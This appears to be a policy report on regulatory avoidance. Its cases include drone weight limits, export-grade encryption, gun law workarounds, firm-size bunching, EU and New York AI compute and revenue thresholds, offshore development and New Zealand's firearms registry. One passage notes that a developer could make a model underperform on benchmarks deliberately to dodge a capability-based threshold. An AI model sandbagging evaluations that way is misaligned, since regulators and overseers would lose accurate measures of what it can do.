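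The FAA's advisory task force derived the 250-gram threshold from the risk to people on the ground. It assumed that an object that hit someone's head with 80 joules of energy had a 30% chance of killing them. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres a second has about 78 joules of kinetic energy. A 900-gram drone, about the weight of DJI's larger folding models at the time, would have 281 joules at that speed. People who bought the lighter drone instead were therefore less likely to kill anyone, which served one purpose of the rule.

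Registration was also meant to make careless pilots traceable, and the 249-gram drone defeated that purpose. The Mini could fly for half an hour and climb into the path of an airliner, but its owner was not on any register. Owners could also exceed the weight threshold without realising. DJI later sold a bigger battery that raised another Mini's weight to about 290 grams, so anyone who fitted it had to register.

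American software companies shortened their encryption keys for a similar reason. From 1992 the government quickly reviewed programs for export if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a Netscape message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. A machine that could try all 1.1 trillion keys in one second would take about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key.

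The weak browsers served the rule's purpose of protecting American intelligence gathering, but many web servers went on supporting "export-grade" encryption for old browsers long after the government relaxed the controls in 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could ask the server for a 512-bit public key, the old export limit for that part of the exchange, and faulty browsers accepted it even though they had requested a stronger one. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. In early scans, more than a third of sites with trusted certificates would supply such a key, including the NSA's public website.

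In May, researchers disclosed a second flaw, Logjam, in export-grade versions of a different method of agreeing on keys. After a week of preparatory calculation, they could break individual connections in about a minute, and they could have done so for 7% of the million most popular websites. Both flaws also affected Americans, though the export rules were never meant to weaken their encryption.

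The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 covered semi-automatic rifles that had a detachable magazine and at least two features from a list, so manufacturers removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and kept selling much the same gun. Connecticut had a similar law, and the rifle used in the Newtown shooting was legal under it. New York responded with the SAFE Act, which reduced the number of listed features needed to ban a rifle from two to one. Gunsmiths then fitted stocks without a separate pistol grip.

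Rifle manufacturers got around California's definition of a detachable magazine by adding a catch that the owner could release only with a tool, such as the tip of a bullet. They argued that this made the magazine fixed. The legislature closed the loophole in 2016 and required owners to register the rifles.

A rifle without a pistol grip fires the same cartridges at the same rate. Supporters of assault weapon laws argue that the grip steadies the gun during rapid fire, so removing it may do some good, but the change mostly defeated the laws' purpose. An owner can also refit the grip at home in a few minutes without anyone knowing, which turns legal avoidance into illegal evasion.

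### How economists measure bunching

Showing that a rule has changed the behaviour of thousands of firms is harder than explaining why one drone weighs 249 grams, because the firms might have been small anyway. Economists look for *bunching*, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold and a gap just above it.

The best-known case is France, where many labour laws begin at 50 employees. Firms of that size have had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a heavier procedure for mass redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a cluster at 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

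To measure an excess of firms just below a threshold, an economist first estimates how many firms there would have been at each size without the law, by fitting a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 employees and the curve gives 200 firms at each size around it, but the data show 300 firms with 48 employees and 500 with 49. The excess is 400 firms, as if every firm that would have had 50 or 51 employees had stayed below 50. About 400 firms should also be missing from the sizes just above the threshold. If they are not, something else may have caused the excess, such as managers' preference for a round number.

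The number of firms clustered just below the threshold indicates how much the rule costs, since firms would not stay small to escape a trivial burden. Garicano and his colleagues estimated that the French laws cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that they reduced GDP by 3.4% if wages could not easily fall, or 0.9% if they could.

Some of those small firms may have had more employees than they declared. In 2022 Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared French companies' declared headcounts with payroll records, and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the cluster at 49 employees. Those firms were evading the law, so the economy had lost less output than it seemed. Firms that stop hiring at 49 and firms that under-report their staff look the same on a graph of declared sizes.

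### Counting the operations in a training run

The EU's line of 10^25 operations and the American states' line of 10^26 stand in for something legislators could not measure in advance, namely what a model will be able to do. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The European Commission (2025) gives them a formula for ordinary large language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

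Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a word or part of one. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), reports 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The model is above the European threshold and below the American one by either method. The table adds two imaginary versions of Llama 3.1 405B and a real Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.

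| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Same model, more data | 405 billion | 42 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Same model, slightly less data | 405 billion | 41 trillion | 9.96 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

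The model in the third row is the equivalent of the 249-gram drone. Its developer has dropped about 2% of the training data, and users would be unlikely to notice the difference.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only a small share of them for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters in use, because the others add no computation. If all 671 billion had been used for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold.

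The Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 operations for a run that really used almost 1.3 × 10^25. An outsider who has to guess some details can be wrong by a factor of two. As with the French headcounts, it would be hard to distinguish a developer that stopped just below the threshold from one that crossed it and understated its estimate.

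### Capability that the count misses

Some training operations improve a model more than others. When legislators first chose these thresholds, nearly all computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers now make much more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. New York and the EU count these operations toward their totals, but a modest number of them can improve a model greatly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 at mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. They thought o3-mini's training had probably not reached 10^26 operations.

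A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. Generating 5 trillion tokens of training text with it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 operations in total. The developer then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on that text and 15 trillion other tokens, which takes another 6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 8 × 10^24, below the European threshold. That total excludes the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model, though some of the small model's ability comes from that training.

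The guidelines do count the compute used to write the text, including discarded drafts, but only if the text stays private. If the developer published it, the small model's total would fall to 6 × 10^24. Few companies would give competitors useful training data to get that reduction. Erben and colleagues had a case for leaving out such text altogether, since an auditor can rarely tell whether a model wrote a document, let alone which model. But the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things to count.

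A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A company could therefore use 9.9 × 10^24 operations to improve a model that took 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, although that is almost enough computation to put a new model over the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and it says it will still judge each case individually.

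These totals exclude the computation a model uses once it is in service. A model can often do better by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question. Erben and colleagues would leave this computation out of the count because the decision to use it is made after training, often by the customer. That is reasonable when deciding what a developer must report before release, but the report may then understate what the model can do a year later.

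### Are compute thresholds still worth having?

Criticism of the thresholds has grown as training methods have changed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were coming to depend on pretraining just as developers were turning to other methods. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU's threshold might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and computation at run time had both become relatively more important, though pretraining still mattered.

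Erben and colleagues accept much of this and still defend the thresholds. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, and can check the developer's figure against its hardware without seeing the model's design. The developers with the most computation can also best afford to comply. An alternative threshold based on benchmark scores could be applied only after training, and a developer could make a model do badly on purpose. One based on training cost would require a decision about which costs to include. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations, half of what the rental price used earlier in this report would give.

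One proposal is to use the threshold only to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. For that purpose, 10^25 operations was judged already too low in 2025, and the proposed threshold is 10^26, reviewed twice a year. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but a regulator with a small staff may have to raise it to keep the number of models manageable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 in April 2025.

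The Commission can counter avoidance by classifying a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that limits its training run to 9.9 × 10^24 operations therefore cannot be sure of avoiding classification. This power also reduces certainty for developers who are not trying to avoid the rules. New York's regulators have no equivalent power, and only the legislature can change the state's threshold.

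### Has anyone trained a model to miss the line?

Nobody appears to have found bunching below either AI threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies may keep models just under a threshold, but give no example of a company that has done so. Erben and colleagues considered whether developers might combine several smaller models to hide the total, and found no evidence that this would become common.

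The lack of evidence means little, because the method that worked in France would not work here. Garicano and his colleagues had records of a very large number of firms, each with a whole number of employees. Only a few dozen models are near the AI thresholds, and many developers don't publish how much computation they used. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 would appear spread between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25, on both sides of the European threshold.

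Developers have other reasons to train smaller models. DeepSeek had to work within American controls on chip exports, and nothing suggests that it designed V3 to avoid a European rule. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the better returns from reinforcement learning. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which probably matters more to developers than avoiding a filing with EU regulators.

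The largest companies are unlikely to shrink training runs to stay below a threshold. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by 80% to get below New York's threshold. That would save perhaps $1 million a year in fees and legal work, while the planned run costs almost $700 million. Developers are more likely to do this at the European threshold, where a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A mid-sized developer might well cut such a run slightly to avoid having to test the model for systemic risks and report incidents to the Commission.

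### Regulating companies instead of models

New York's register has a second threshold, $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Few companies will turn away sales to stay under it. If a fifth of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, turning away $5 million of sales costs a company $1 million, about as much as registering would. So only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and about $505 million would gain by turning away sales, though others might delay some December invoices until January.

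The bigger weakness of a revenue threshold is that income comes late. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not have to register until 2028, however large its models. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A developer also escapes New York's register by staying below either threshold. The register would be much harder to avoid if exceeding one threshold were enough to require registration.

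Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They expected only five to ten firms to be involved in frontier development in the United States. Such a rule would have covered o3-mini because OpenAI made it, regardless of its training cost.

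The joint proposal makes a good argument that some dangers come from the company and not from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A hundred small models working together might do what one large model can, even though each falls below the threshold. A law that covers the company can also avoid having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that developers were already changing their models almost weekly. Under the proposal, a company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using, and between reports if it made a major change.

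Companies can also stay below a threshold based on spending, and accounting gives them more ways to do so than engineering does. A company that uses one cluster both to train models and to answer customers' questions must decide how much of the cluster's cost counts as research. It could also divide the research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would be obvious. New York has dealt with part of the problem by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Neither answer settles how to divide a shared cluster's cost between research and customer service.

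Small developers are the harder problem because, if dangerous abilities become cheap, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They still think the largest companies need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear first at those companies.

Neither kind of line would catch ESM3, an existing model that designs proteins. The start-up that built it raised $142 million in 2024, far less than the proposed spending line, and training the model took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use its power to classify the model anyway. But a developer below the line has no duty to notify the Commission, so it would have to learn of the next such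 model some other way.

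## Development that moves abroad or out of sight

Instead of trimming a model to fit under a threshold, a developer can keep the model as it is and escape the rule by moving the work elsewhere or giving up the customers the rule covers. In the 1990s, programmers wrote encryption outside the United States so that US rules would not apply, and in 2015 several cryptocurrency exchanges stopped serving customers in New York to avoid the state's rules. Americans who wanted a gun without a serial number could assemble one at home from a kit.

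### Encryption written outside the United States

American export controls covered encryption that left the country, but not programs that foreigners wrote elsewhere. The free operating system OpenBSD took advantage of this. It explained on its website that it shipped cryptography "because we can," as the project was based in Canada, which put no significant restriction on exporting free encryption software. It specifically asked non-American cryptographers for help. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis 1999) noted that everyone doing the project's cryptographic work did so outside countries with restrictive laws.

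OpenBSD's founder already lived in Calgary, so the project had not fled to Canada. The Canadian programmer Henry Spencer pointed out in 2000 that Canada's export rules were much like the American ones, except for a blanket exemption for "public domain" software. He also thought Canadian officials applied their rules more sensibly.

FreeS/WAN, a program for encrypting internet traffic, was a closer case of relocation. Its founder, John Gilmore, was American, but most of the work took place in Canada. According to FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions*, the project could not accept even small bug fixes from US citizens or residents, because these might bring the whole program under American law. Americans could still report bugs on the public mailing list. The project kept the ban on American code after the United States relaxed its rules in January 2000, because it found parts of the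 new rules unclear. Working offshore therefore meant giving up code from programmers in the country with the largest software industry.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues tried to count the encryption products made outside the United States. The team, based mainly at George Washington University, updated a database begun in 1993. They posted appeals to mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web, and in three weeks added 149 products to the 656 already listed. The 805 products came from 35 countries, and at least 167 used strong encryption.

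Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study. The count also mixes new products with ones the team had previously missed, and it doesn't measure how many people used them. Three years earlier, a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated the world market.

The better evidence of displacement comes from particular companies. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a federal advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American firms sales of banking software as well as encryption. Some American companies, including Sun and RSA,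 bought expertise abroad and kept it there so they could ship products from countries with looser rules.

Even so, Hoffman and colleagues did not think the technology was leaving the United States, because they believed other countries already had the expertise. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise during a debate over whether governments should require a way into encrypted products. They asked the more than 250,000 readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for examples, received about 600, and found others in app stores and online lists. Their final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Foreign and American products were advertised as equally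 strong, and 44% of the foreign ones were free.

The number of foreign products found fell from 805 in 1999 to 546 in the later survey, after the United States had relaxed its controls. The drop does not show that programmers had moved back, because both surveys were incomplete, few of the 1999 products were still around, and the later team thought that easy downloads meant the world needed fewer products.

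Schneier and colleagues also describe how easily such software moves between countries. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phone calls, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt stopped work on it the same year, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it in separate versions. The survey concluded that clever criminals would easily switch to foreign products if American ones had to give the police access. It also acknowledged that the most widely used products were American, and that people unworried about surveillance would probably keep using them. A national rule can therefore cover most users but miss the criminals it was aimed at.

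### Guns without serial numbers

American police call a home-made gun without a serial number a "ghost gun". Most states have no gun register for its maker to evade, and federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use. But police normally trace a gun through its serial number and the records of the dealer who sold it. USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019* reports that, of the privately made guns submitted between 2017 and 2021, federal officials traced only about 1% to an original purchaser.

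The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counts the privately made firearms that police recover and report to it. The counts below come from its *Privately Made Firearms*, and the totals for all guns come from a companion ATF report.

| Year | Privately made firearms | All trace requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
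| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

ATF acknowledges that some of the rise occurred because police learned to recognise and report these guns, but it also thinks police have recovered many more than they have submitted. It is harder to say whether the owners would otherwise have bought an ordinary gun. In 2022 and 2023, about 6% of those whose age was known were under 18. A licensed dealer could not legally have sold a gun to any of them, but kits let them avoid the dealer's checks.

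A rule that took effect in August 2022 treated certain kits and unfinished parts as firearms, so their sellers had to get a federal licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Recoveries grew by 41% in 2022 but hardly rose in 2023. The 2023 total includes 5,816 devices that convert a semi-automatic gun to automatic fire, twice as many as in 2022. Without them, recoveries fell by 11%, though a second breakdown in the same report shows fewer of these devices. The drop may reflect the rule, but state laws and lawsuits against kit sellers were changing the market at the same time.

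New York City police seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). They seized 199 by 10 August 2026, down from 304 by the same date in 2024. A police spokesperson credited the decline to enforcement, lawsuits and state limits on shipments, but said 3D-printed guns were still increasing. If so, pressure on sellers reduced one source of untraceable guns while another, which has no seller to regulate, kept growing.

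The ATF's ghost gun rule has survived one legal challenge and partly failed another. In March 2025 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that it was "not facially inconsistent" with the Gun Control Act, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The majority found that the act covered at least some of the weapons in the rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. The decision left open whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found it unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). He found that it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His order protects only one company and the members of a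 gun rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally ...* (2026).

### Cryptocurrency firms and New York

Companies have already left New York over a technology licence. In June 2015 the state's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the AI office DIGIT, introduced the "BitLicense" for businesses that hold or exchange cryptocurrency for New Yorkers. Companies had until 8 August to apply or stop serving the state, and officials could refuse an application. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of applying at about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time.

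At least ten companies announced that they were leaving, among them the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift. Kraken said the licence cost more than the New York market was worth to it. ShapeShift objected to collecting personal information about its customers. Others stayed, and the department received 22 applications by the deadline. Applicants could keep operating while they waited, which mattered because the department had issued only three of the new licences by early 2017. Coinbase received the third, and Bitstamp got one in 2019. Gemini and itBit obtained trust company charters, which let them do the same business.

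Reports of an exodus from New York come mostly from the companies' own announcements. Nobody knows how many of these companies would have failed or left anyway, or how many start-ups avoided the state from the beginning. Most of the departing firms also had little in New York to move. Kraken was based in San Francisco and Bitfinex operated from abroad, so they gave up New York customers without relocating any developers.

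It is also unclear whether everyone who said they were leaving did. New York's attorney general accused Bitfinex of continuing to serve New Yorkers, and in 2021 Bitfinex and its affiliate Tether paid $18.5 million to settle claims including that they had misled customers about their finances. They admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to stop trading with New Yorkers.

Whether an exchange stayed in New York depended largely on its size. The state has about 6% of the American population, so an exchange with $1 million of revenue from American customers might earn $60,000 there, less than the cost of applying, while one with $50 million would earn $3 million. New York's AI register covers only companies large enough to earn more in the state than registration costs. A developer with revenue of $500 million, half of it American, would lose $20 million of sales by leaving if New York accounted for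 8% of its American revenue. At a 20% margin, that is $4 million of profit, compared with about $1 million a year to register under the earlier assumptions.

### What ties a frontier developer down

Encryption development was easy to move abroad because a few people could write the software on ordinary computers, using published mathematics, and customers anywhere could download it. The table compares encryption with home-made guns and AI on these conditions, using the computing prices from earlier sections.

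| Condition | Encryption software | Home-made guns | Training a frontier model | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | A few programmers | One | Usually hundreds | One or two engineers |
| Equipment | A home computer | A kit or a 3D printer | Computing worth $139 million or more | 16 rented chips, about $32 an hour |
| Is the knowledge public? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
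| Can it reach users anywhere? | Yes, by download | Only by shipping or local sale | Yes, over the internet | Yes, by download |

The equipment is the biggest obstacle to moving frontier training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) observes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear technology have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which would limit serious developers to a handful of giant companies and their partners.

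Developers of AI need data centres with chips and power, but not necessarily in a particular country. For instance, OpenAI and its partners announced a very large computing site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. American export controls limit where the best chips can go, so a company that wanted to escape federal rules by moving abroad might need federal permission to take its equipment. Moving between states is easier, but a company that did so would still have to register in New York unless it gave up its customers there.

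Belfield accepts that his argument would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites. Large companies already train some models across several of their own data centres, but those sites are easy to find. Epoch AI estimated that groups linking scattered computers over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier training in late 2025, though the amount was growing quickly.

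A finished model is much easier to move than the equipment that trained it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. The recipient doesn't need the original developer's chips, staff or investors. An open-weight model resembles a gun kit in that someone else has already done the difficult part.

### Chinese models in American companies

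The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest American ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive had said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

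These examples show that well-known companies use the models, but not how many do or for how much of their work. The chairs were also arguing for restrictions. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

New York's register will miss much of this use. If a company in Manhattan downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented computers, it has not trained a frontier model, so it does not have to register. The model's developer may not have to either. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about a thirtieth of the computation at which New York's rules start to apply. A richer Chinese company with a larger model might meet both thresholds, but it could argue that it had only published a file and that someone else was operating the model in New York.

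There is no sign that any of these companies chose a Chinese model to avoid American regulation. Customers do not have to register any model they use, and New York's fee is too small to raise prices enough to drive many of them away.

A licence that delayed releases could send customers to foreign developers. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind the best American one, and federal officials take six months to approve each new American model. Customers could then download a Chinese model of about the same ability on the day the American one went on sale. Encryption controls put American browser makers in a worse position than this, because foreign firms could sell a stronger product immediately. But American AI developers could still sell their already approved models, and some customers would pay more for a supplier they trusted. The Chinese government could also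 cut off future models by tightening its export rules.

### Products withheld from Europe

Several times, AI companies have released a product elsewhere and kept it out of the European Union. They usually blame European law, but outsiders have confirmed only some of these explanations.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Company's explanation | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a wide release elsewhere | Talks with regulators | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
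| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024, arrived in March 2025 | Privacy regulators' objections to training on Europeans' posts | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay the training |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition rules that might force Apple to open its system to rivals | Officials disputed the need for a delay |
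| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence excluded European developers from September 2024 | An unpredictable regulatory environment | Nothing about the reason |

The evidence is best for Bard and Meta's assistant, because regulators publicly described their own part in the delay. Apple's case is less clear. The competition rules Apple blamed probably influenced its decision, because they did not cover the Mac's operating system, and European Mac users could use the features in American English before they reached iPhones there. Translation might also have contributed to the wait, since the iPhone features reached Europe in the same software update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. This evidence does not show that the rules required the delay, and the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would restrict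 competition.

Meta's explanation for Llama is the hardest to test, because a company lobbying against European rules has a reason to blame them whatever else influenced its decision. No company in the four cases cited the AI Act's duty to notify the Commission of a large model. The disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, and resolving those costs much more than sending a notice, so the cases are weak evidence that notification alone would keep a model out of Europe.

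### When a large market binds foreign sellers

Foreign companies often have to follow the rules of large markets, which the law professor Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants European customers must obey European law wherever its engineers work. As a modest example, Google gave users more information and more control over their data before it launched its Bard chatbot in Europe, and the Irish regulator dropped its objection. A company may also apply the same standards worldwide if keeping two versions costs more.

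This reasoning depends on the company having something to lose. Clearview AI, an American firm that collected billions of photographs from the internet for facial recognition, says European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, said the earlier fines had not changed its behaviour, and began looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

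A developer can also withhold a product from one market without changing anything elsewhere, as Meta did with Llama in Europe. But Meta excluded Europeans only through the licence, so a European programmer could still find copies of the weights online, and would risk a dispute with Meta more than action by a regulator.

Foreign models that people can download are the hardest to regulate. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download the model's weights and run them on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

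## Registration tied to purchases, suppliers and customers

A government that cannot find everyone who should register can require them to do so when they do something that leaves a record, such as making a purchase or renewing a licence. These *trigger events* raise the chance of detection (p in the decision rule) because officials learn of them. Gatekeepers must refuse to deal with anyone unregistered, which raises the benefit of being registered (B). New Zealand's firearms registry relies mainly on trigger events, while most AI proposals rely on gatekeepers.

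### New Zealand's firearms registry

New Zealand opened its firearms registry on 24 June 2023 as part of its response to the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch. The government already licensed gun owners but did not know which guns most of them owned. Owners had up to five years to register their guns online for free, according to Inside Government's *Govt loads digital firearms registry regulations*. But anyone who bought a gun had to register it and all their other guns within 30 days.

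The Firearms Safety Authority's *Delivery and Performance Summary* (2025) lists the other triggers for registration, which include applying for a licence, moving house, selling or importing a gun, reporting one stolen and facing enforcement action. The Authority says licence holders who do none of these things have until 24 June 2028 to register their guns or declare that they have none.

In June 2025 the government made buying ammunition a trigger for registration too. The Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) gives three reasons. Owners buy ammunition more often than guns. Someone who buys it is probably using his guns, which are easier to steal when they are out of the safe. Spreading registrations over five years would also prevent a rush at the deadline. The seller must check the buyer's licence and record the sale for the registry, but does not have to check whether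 the buyer has registered any guns. There are fewer than 500 sellers, so officials can supervise them far more easily than 220,000 owners.

On the day a trigger occurs, the authority emails the owner. It sends reminders after 16 and 32 days, then contacts the owner twice more by phone or letter. After about two months it issues a formal notice, and after 75 days it considers suspending or revoking the licence. This sequence resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and licensing gives officials the continuing relationship with owners on which the pyramid depends.

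Few cases reach the later stages of enforcement. The authority recorded 71,893 trigger events in the year to June 2025 and had resolved 97% of them by the end of that period. It issued 1,429 formal notices about the registry, or about one for every 50 events. By May 2025, 28 people had lost their licences at least partly because of the registry, according to the Firearms Safety Authority (2025). The 97% is a share of events rather than people. The registry grew by only about 35,000 people between August 2024 and June 2025, so many of the events must have involved owners who were already on it or who had caused several events.

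The table shows the registry's growth. The August 2024 figures come from a hunting forum post, *Firearms Safety Authority*, which quotes the official dashboard. The January 2025 percentage comes from the Ministry of Justice, the 2026 figures from New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026), and the rest from the authority's own publications.

| Date | Licence holders registered | All licence holders | Share |
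|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 56,032 | 231,874 | 24% |
| January 2025 | about 74,000 | about 231,000 | 32% |
| 1 May 2025 | 81,400 | 229,022 | 36% |
| June 2025 | about 91,000 | 227,995 | 40% |
| 22 June 2026 | 138,115 | 219,955 | 63% |

By June 2026 these owners had registered 683,435 guns, or about five each. The police expect the total to reach 1.1 million by mid-2028, which assumes the remaining owners have as many each. They may have fewer, since people who shoot often are more likely to have already done something that requires them to register.

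Registrations rose from roughly 3,000 a month before May 2025 to about 4,100 a month afterwards. The ammunition trigger probably helped, but licence renewals also trigger registration, and they were rising towards a peak in 2026. In early 2025, about 30% of registrants had signed up without any trigger. Some of the other 70% might also have registered by then without one.

Owners can also put off registering by not buying anything. In the ministry's 2024 consultation on the registry, one respondent said that owners were delaying gun purchases for this reason, and others worried about dealers' sales. This is thin evidence, but the rules do give owners a reason to delay. Because buying ammunition also triggers registration, that reason applies even to owners who want only cartridges.

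### What the 63% leaves out

New Zealand knows how many people hold a gun licence, so nobody has to guess the denominator, as they do for American and Canadian gun registries. The 63% registration figure understates compliance, because most of the other 37% have broken no rule. Nothing has yet triggered their duty to register, and the final deadline has not passed. They include the people with the least contact with officials, who may be the hardest to register.

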